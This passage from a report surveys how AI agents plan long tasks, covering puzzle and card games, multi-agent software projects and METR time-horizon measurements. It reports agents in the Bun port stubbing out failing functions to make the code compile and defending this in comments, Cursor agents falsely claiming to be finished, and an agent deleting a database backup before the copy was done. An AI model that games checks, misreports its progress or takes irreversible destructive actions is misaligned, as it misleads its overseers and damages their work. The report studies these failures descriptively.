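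Some other harnesses prescribe much more. Nvidia's *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) instructs the agent to pick out the few facts that drive a game, write a program that predicts the result of each action, correct the program whenever a prediction fails, and use it to search for a route once it is reliable. Sol scored 85.1% this way. People supplied a method for discovering the steps, though the agents had to work out the details for each game. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, warns that such systems differ in so many ways that their scores don't show which part helped. *VISTA*'s results suggest, however, that a prescribed program of this kind isn't necessary.

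Human additions can even make a system play worse. In ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1*, the winning team, Tufa Labs, reports that its small model played worse with the team's hand-made tools than with code the model improvised. The third-placed team got its best result after switching off most of what it had built.

The *VISTA* and Nvidia scores are all for public games, which are easier than the hidden ones. Han and colleagues also acknowledge that their models came out after those games and may have been trained on them. The adapter runs that ARC Prize itself did on hidden games are stronger evidence.

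### Astra's shorthand

Since ARC Prize can't read the reasoning that the adapter preserves, the best view of how Astra plans comes from the notes it chose to carry forward. It invented a compact notation for them. One game has coloured parts that grow, shrink and rotate, and Astra referred to each by its colour number. Here are three of its notes:

- "Lengths: 14=1" records the current state of a part.
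- "9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)" gives the position of the control for each operation.
- "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" is a plan with three steps in order.

The third note treats a change in length as one unit, even if it takes several clicks, and the second gives Astra the information it needs to turn that unit into clicks. This is temporal abstraction, with the units placed in order, in a game whose rules nobody had explained. The plan also lengthens part 8 and later shortens it again, presumably because the longer state was a subgoal that made the next change possible.

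The model may not follow the plan it writes. That is less of a worry when the harness deletes private reasoning, because a plan that lasts several turns then has to be in the visible record. Still, ARC Prize selected these examples because they stood out, and nobody has edited such a note to see whether Astra's moves change.

Astra's efficiency supports the view that it worked out the rules before acting on them. With the adapter at maximum effort, it beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. The foundation had expected AI to need far more exploration than people, even in games it won. The foundation now finds that leading models tend either to fail a game or, once they understand it, to play about as efficiently as people.

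### Programs that Astra wrote for itself

In a separate test, ARC Prize ran Astra in PRO-LONG, the harness by Fox and colleagues that keeps a searchable log, and let Astra run its own code. For each game, Astra built tools that could include a program to read the board, a model of the rules, a search procedure and a planner.

Astra divided a maze game with guards and moving patrols into navigation, combat and timing, and added each part when the game required it. It began with a program for finding routes, then wrote a second to handle combat and a third to predict where the patrols would go. A fourth compared the predictions with what happened on the screen.

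Here the model wrote both the rules to be searched and the search itself, whereas programmers wrote AlphaGo's search. People provided the log and a place to run code. ARC Prize advises treating the result as the combined performance of a model and its tools, because its human testers had no code or scratch pad.

### Small worlds with fixed goals

ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone but doesn't claim that Astra is a general intelligence. It notes that the games have a narrow format, with fixed rules and goals and no element of chance. A rule Astra discovers on one turn stays true on the next. In Minecraft, by contrast, a creeper can destroy an agent's supplies even if its plan is sound.

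The games are also short. The human baseline for the 25 public games averages about 685 actions per game over six or more levels, so a typical level takes fewer moves than a game of Go. People who finished a game usually needed about eight minutes. Many games have an undo button, which makes mistakes easier to reverse than in NetHack. These results are good evidence that a model can discover an unfamiliar goal and find its own steps towards it, but the games are too short to test whether it could keep doing so for days.

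### Phone games and a new card game

*AI GameStore* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) used a wider range of games. A language model wrote simplified versions of 100 popular games from Apple's App Store and Steam, and people tested and corrected them. Players received a description of the game and its controls, so they had less to discover than in ARC-AGI-3. Each of the 106 human players played ten games, for two minutes per game.

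The best of seven models reached 8.5% of the human median, even though the test harness paused the game every second to let the models think. The models made practically no progress on 30% to 40% of the games. They did worst on games that required memory, planning or learning how the game's world works. Slow reactions don't seem to explain the low scores, because the models did about as badly on puzzles and turn-based games.

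Those models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are now old. In October 2026, Han and colleagues reported that Sol, using their harness, exceeded the human median on the ten public games. The other 90 games are private, so this result doesn't show how Sol would do on the full set.

Slay the Spire 2, a card game released in March 2026, requires longer plans. *Claude Plays Slay the Spire 2*, a blog post about an early attempt with $100 of API credits, explains that the player fights a series of battles with a hand of cards and limited energy. The player also chooses a path on a branching map and adds cards to the deck between fights, and a card that seems weak now may be essential ten battles later.

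The game came out after Sol's training data ended. OpenAI describes a demonstration by Ethan Mollick in which Sol won one of the game's randomised daily challenges. This is impressive, but it is only one win, and Sol may have used advice about the first Slay the Spire, a similar game. Epoch AI's page *Benjamin Ou*, which lists that researcher's reports, gives broader results from October 2026. On the two games, leading models won more than 90% of the time at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. A few months earlier, leading models could barely win the first game.

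### A board game played ten times

Epoch AI, which studies progress in AI, also tests whether models get better at a game by playing it. The game is Earthborne Rangers, a fairly obscure board game about exploring a wilderness. One playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours. The models receive the rules and can keep notes, but they have to discover the 21 objectives that earn points.

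Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) found little evidence that models learned over repeated games, and they scored far below expert players. An independent audit found that the models often left contradictions in their notes uncorrected, a problem that also held Claude back in Pokémon's Cinnabar Mansion.

Astra then got a perfect score in more than half its attempts, largely by exploiting one card that lets a player avoid much of the planning for travel and fatigue. The best human player had used the same card. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* calls this a legitimate approach, but Epoch AI banned the card because it wanted the test to measure more than whether a player can discover one trick.

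Models now also learn from practice. In one setting, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, and other recent models achieved two or three more. The models could carry what they learned from one playthrough to the next only through their own notes and compaction.

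## Software projects and computer work

An ARC-AGI-3 level takes a few dozen moves, whereas a large software project can take weeks. In 2026, several people let groups of language-model agents write programs of 100,000 to a million lines, mostly without supervision. The projects differed in whether people or models divided the work, put the parts in order and decided what counted as finished.

### Sixteen agents write a C compiler

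A compiler translates the code a person writes into instructions that a processor can run. In February 2026, Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for the C language from scratch. The work took two weeks and cost just under $20,000. The 100,000-line program can compile Linux for three families of processor, and it passes 99% of most compiler test suites.

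The harness ran in an endless loop, starting an agent, waiting for it to finish, and then starting another with an empty history. In the prompt, Carlini stated the problem and told the agents to break it into small pieces and work out what to do next, but didn't list the pieces. An agent claimed a task by creating a small file named after it, and if two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software forced the second to choose another. No agent was in charge, and most took what Carlini calls the "next most obvious" problem.

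The agents therefore chose the order of their work, but Carlini did a lot to make the next step obvious. He put most of his effort into tests and other feedback, because agents with a faulty test will solve the wrong problem. When he saw a new kind of mistake, he designed a test for it. He also gave some agents specialized jobs, such as merging duplicated code or writing documentation.

This arrangement stopped working when the agents reached the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Until then, each agent could work on a different failing test or a different small program. The kernel was one huge task, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Unlike the Gemini agents in Minecraft, which had divided a shared goal among themselves, these agents did not find a way to split up the task.

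Carlini divided the work for them using GCC, an established C compiler. In his new test, GCC compiled most of the kernel's files and Claude's compiler compiled a random selection. If the kernel worked, the bug wasn't in that selection. If it failed, the agent could compile some of the suspect files with GCC instead and try again. With one faulty file among 1,000, an agent that halved the suspects each time would find it in about ten builds. Agents that started from different selections could now work on different bugs.

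Compiler textbooks also describe the usual stages of a compiler, so the model had probably learned them in training, although the agents had no internet access. In *The Claude C Compiler*, the programmer Simon Willison quotes a review by Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler tools and found the result more like a "competent textbook implementation" than an experimental research compiler.

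The compiler still has serious gaps. The code it produces is less efficient than GCC's, even with its optimisations switched on and GCC's switched off. It calls GCC for one stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, because its own code for that stage takes over 60 kilobytes and Linux allows only 32. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones. The result depended on the model's ability as well as the tests. Carlini had set the same project for earlier models, and one of them, Opus 4.5, could write a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program.

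### Cursor's browser and its planners

Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, had less success with agents that organised themselves. In January 2026 it presented a web browser written by hundreds of agents. Wilson Lin, in *Towards self-driving codebases*, later described the designs that had failed along the way:

1. A single agent wrote a detailed plan and tried to follow it, while Lin told it to keep going. It lost track and announced success far too early.
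2. Several agents took tasks from a chart of which parts depended on which. They couldn't communicate, and people had to start each one by hand.
3. Agents with equal roles coordinated through a shared file. Twenty of them worked at the speed of one to three, because they spent most of their time waiting for access to the file. They also avoided the difficult parts.
4. A planner wrote the plan, an executor took charge of it, workers did the tasks, and a judge decided whether to go round again. The slowest worker held up the rest, and the plan was hard to change.
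5. One executor both planned and supervised. It stopped giving out enough tasks, did some of the work itself and claimed to be finished when it wasn't.

In the final design, a root planner is responsible for the whole goal and writes no code. It can hand part of the goal to a subplanner, which can divide that part again. Each worker does one task on its own copy of the code and sends back a report, including any concerns. This system ran for a week without intervention and at its peak saved about 1,000 sets of changes an hour.

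The models chose the tasks and their order and could divide a goal at several levels, which is task decomposition on a large scale. But people chose the levels after watching simpler arrangements fail. Lin suggests that the resemblance to a human software team is emergent, because nobody trained the models to work this way. That may be true of how well the models filled their roles, but not of the roles themselves, which Cursor's researchers designed.

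Carlini's agents also had equal roles, and they managed without a planner. Each locked only its own task, so they didn't have to queue for one file, and they had hundreds of separate tests to choose from. The two teams also used different models, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered most.

The browser's goal was vaguer than the compiler's. Agents told to implement web standards spent time on features that pages rarely use. Lin blames the specification for an early design that couldn't grow into a full browser. The team rewrote its instructions as it learned, for instance to require reasonable speed and rule out certain ready-made libraries. The Decoder quotes Cursor's conclusion that the harness and the models matter, "but the prompts matter more".

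In the January version, a judge agent also decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was complete (Willison, 2026, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*). Lin says that Cursor never intended the browser for outside use and expected it to have flaws. The project is therefore good evidence that agents can make continued progress on a large project, but weaker evidence that their plan led to a sound product.

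### Porting Bun from Zig to Rust

Bun is a popular program for running and packaging JavaScript code. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), its creator, Jarred Sumner, describes using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from Zig into Rust, a programming language that automatically prevents many memory errors. The translation took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner.

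Sumner chose the order of the main stages:

1. Write a guide that matches Zig patterns to Rust ones, and work out how long each piece of data must stay in memory.
2. Translate three files as a trial, then all 1,448.
3. Fix the errors that the Rust compiler reports.
4. Get Bun's individual commands to run.
5. Fix the failing tests, first on one machine and then on every supported platform.
6. Remove duplication and tidy the code.

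Sumner ran about 50 automated workflows over those stages. In a typical one, one copy of Claude did a piece of work, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied the corrections. Up to 64 copies worked at once. Sumner monitored the output, and when something went wrong, he had Claude change the workflow instead of correcting the code by hand.

Some agents achieved the stated subgoal without doing what Sumner wanted. They got the code to compile by replacing functions that contained errors with empty ones, and wrote long comments defending these workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

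Sumner decided what the stages were, but Claude did some of the planning within them. It wrote the workflows at Sumner's request. When parts of the new program turned out to depend on one another in a circle, one workflow determined where each piece of code should go and a second moved it.

Success meant passing Bun's existing tests. They make more than a million checks on each of the three platforms for which Sumner gives figures, and he merged the new version once they had all passed on every platform. Even so, 19 known faults got through. One came from a safety check that looked almost the same in both languages. Zig always runs the code inside the check, but Rust leaves it out of the version that users receive, and that code included a step Bun needed.

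### What an old program or a test suite supplies

Someone who ports a program starts with one that is already divided into parts. Bun's old code was split into files and functions, and its programmers had settled what each function receives and returns. Sumner could give the files to different agents because each file was a complete example of how its replacement should behave. The agents had to make thousands of local decisions about Rust, but they didn't have to decide how to divide Bun into parts.

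A test suite supplies less of the plan. Like a set of milestone rewards, it replaces one distant goal with many nearer ones that the agent can check for itself, but it doesn't specify how to build anything. Tests usually leave the order of work open, although simple ones tend to come first because they depend on fewer working parts. Error messages work similarly. After one reorganisation of Bun, the Rust compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which is too many for one person to work through but only about 250 for each of 64 agents.

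This help depends on the goals being fairly independent of one another. Before Carlini brought in GCC, the Linux kernel gave his agents a single large goal and no easy way to share it. This table compares who did the planning in the three projects:

| Project | Who divided the work | Who ordered it | Who defined success |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | Mostly the agents; Carlini assigned special roles and split up the kernel | Mostly the agents | Carlini, through tests and GCC |
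| Cursor's browser | Planner agents, in roles that people designed | Planner agents | People's instructions, with a judge agent in the January version |
| Bun | Bun's earlier programmers, Sumner and some workflows | Sumner set the stages; workflows handled details | Bun's programmers, through existing tests |

### METR's time horizon

Three successful projects don't show how often models succeed. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, runs models on a fixed set of software tasks and compares the results with how long the tasks take people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time human experts need for tasks that the model is expected to complete in half of its attempts. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model works. When models succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people.

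METR first estimates how long each task takes a skilled person who is new to the project. It then runs the model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. One way to write such a curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%. Setting p to 80% gives

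t = h / 4^(1/β)

When β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of four hours would complete 80% of one-hour tasks, so people who need reliable work can expect it only on tasks much shorter than the 50% horizon.

The constant-error formula used for long puzzles predicts a smaller gap, with the 80% horizon at about a third of the 50% horizon. But tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. METR estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate therefore partly reflects which kinds of task a model can do, as well as how often it makes mistakes.

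The highest values are unreliable because METR has few tasks that are long enough. In January 2026, METR (2026) had 228 tasks, of which 31 took at least eight hours. It had timed people on only five of those and estimated the rest. Even for Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the margin of error was 2.3 times the main estimate. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. If a model completes most of the longest tasks, the point where its success rate falls to 50% lies beyond the available data, and a few results can change the estimate a lot.

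### A long task may need few subgoals

METR tries to exclude tasks that are long only because they contain many separate jobs. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do them at once. A typical long task, such as debugging a complex system, requires sequencing because each fix reveals another problem and the solver has to remember what it has already tried.

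The time horizon doesn't measure how many subgoals a model sets. A programmer might spend two hours on a task because she has to learn an unfamiliar library, try a small example and then build the real program. A model that knows the library might write the program in one attempt. METR reports that models often take fewer actions than people for this reason. A longer horizon can therefore come from more knowledge, fewer errors, better recovery from errors or better planning.

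People also choose METR's tasks. Each task is self-contained, with clear instructions and an answer that a program can score. METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and that their results fall substantially when evaluators judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring.

Two other reports show how much harder it is to work without that kind of structure. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an automated research intern, which does well-defined tasks under human direction. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) adds that people had to intervene in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour agent tasks. That figure doesn't distinguish supplying a new plan from correcting a small mistake, but it shows that an agent can succeed at a long task without working independently.

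Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected the results in both cases. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol ended similarly. Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, but they suggest that agents can organise the programming for a study without being able to judge what would make the study convincing. The agents had no test suite for checking that.

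### Where agents fail as tasks get longer

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) separates two properties of a task that a single measure of length combines. Intrinsic horizon is the smallest number of actions that can complete the task. In the paper's example, buying wireless headphones for under $200 has an intrinsic horizon of eight, even if an inefficient agent takes more actions. Compositional depth counts nested subgoals or decisions, so a plain sequence of steps has a depth of one, however long it is.

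Researchers collected more than 3,100 runs by versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4 on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robot tasks. They made the tasks longer either by inserting necessary steps or by joining several independent tasks. As the tasks grew, errors in planning and memory became the main causes of failure. In two examples of planning errors, the agents knew useful actions but put them in the wrong order. One agent deleted a database backup before it had finished copying the data, which left no way to recover. The other, a robot, tried to stack blocks before it had cleared a space for them.

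The study can't fully separate length from depth, because its extensions increase both. METR also wouldn't count some of the study's joined tasks as long, since different agents could do the parts separately. Another language model classified the failures, and its labels agreed well with human ones, but the team checked this on only 40 runs. The results are useful for finding common mistakes, but less useful for predicting the exact length at which a newer model will fail.

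### Adding a planning stage

If poor planning causes many failures, making an agent write subgoals should help. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026) tested this on WebArena-Lite, a set of tasks on realistic websites. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been getting stuck partway through nearly half its attempts. When the harness made it plan with explicit subgoals while it worked, its success rate rose by about 10 percentage points.

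They also used milestones to train Gemma3-12B, a much smaller model, through reinforcement learning that rewarded it for reaching these subgoals as well as the final goal. The share of tasks it completed rose from 6.4% to 43.0%. That rise overstates the effect of the milestones because it compares a trained model with an untrained one. WebRL, an earlier training method without these milestones, had reached 38.4%, though with a different model.

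Training can also lengthen an agent's runs without giving it explicit subgoals. *KLong* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on recordings of Claude Sonnet 4.5 reproducing research papers. The recordings were too long for the model to read at once, so the team cut them into overlapping pieces and put the task and the paper at the start of each. This raised the model's score on a test of reproducing papers from 38.6 to 55.9, and its average number of turns from 115 to 733. Reinforcement learning with gradually longer time limits then raised the score to 62.6. Because the team cut the recordings to fit the model's reading limit rather than the structure of the task, the model had to learn any ordering of steps from the stronger model's behaviour.

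Zheng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OneDayAgent*, measured what a decomposition stage adds to a harness for everyday computer work, such as researching a topic and revising a slide presentation. The model first divides the request into at most six subtasks and does them in order. A verification stage then compares the finished work with the original request and sends it for repair if something is missing. The team switched each stage on and off with the same model, GLM-5.2, on 104 tasks:

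| Stages in use | Score | Minutes per task | Tool calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.771 | 27.6 | 28.4 |
| Decomposition only | 0.804 | 38.1 | 45.7 |
| Verification only | 0.804 | 29.7 | 29.3 |
| Both | 0.821 | 53.6 | 51.6 |

Decomposition alone raised the completion rate by 3.3 percentage points, or three to four of the 104 tasks. Verification alone added as much and took only about two extra minutes per task. Adding decomposition to verification gained another 1.7 points but made each task take 80% longer, and a gain that small could easily be due to chance. Voyager's results in Minecraft also suggested that checking the work mattered more than the better-known part of the design.

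The simplest version beat the full harness on 12 tasks, so a compulsory plan can make results worse. The small average gain doesn't mean that decomposition is unimportant, because GLM-5.2 could still divide the task in its own reasoning with the stage switched off. The experiment therefore measures the benefit of making a model write down its subtasks first, which is smaller for a model that already plans well.
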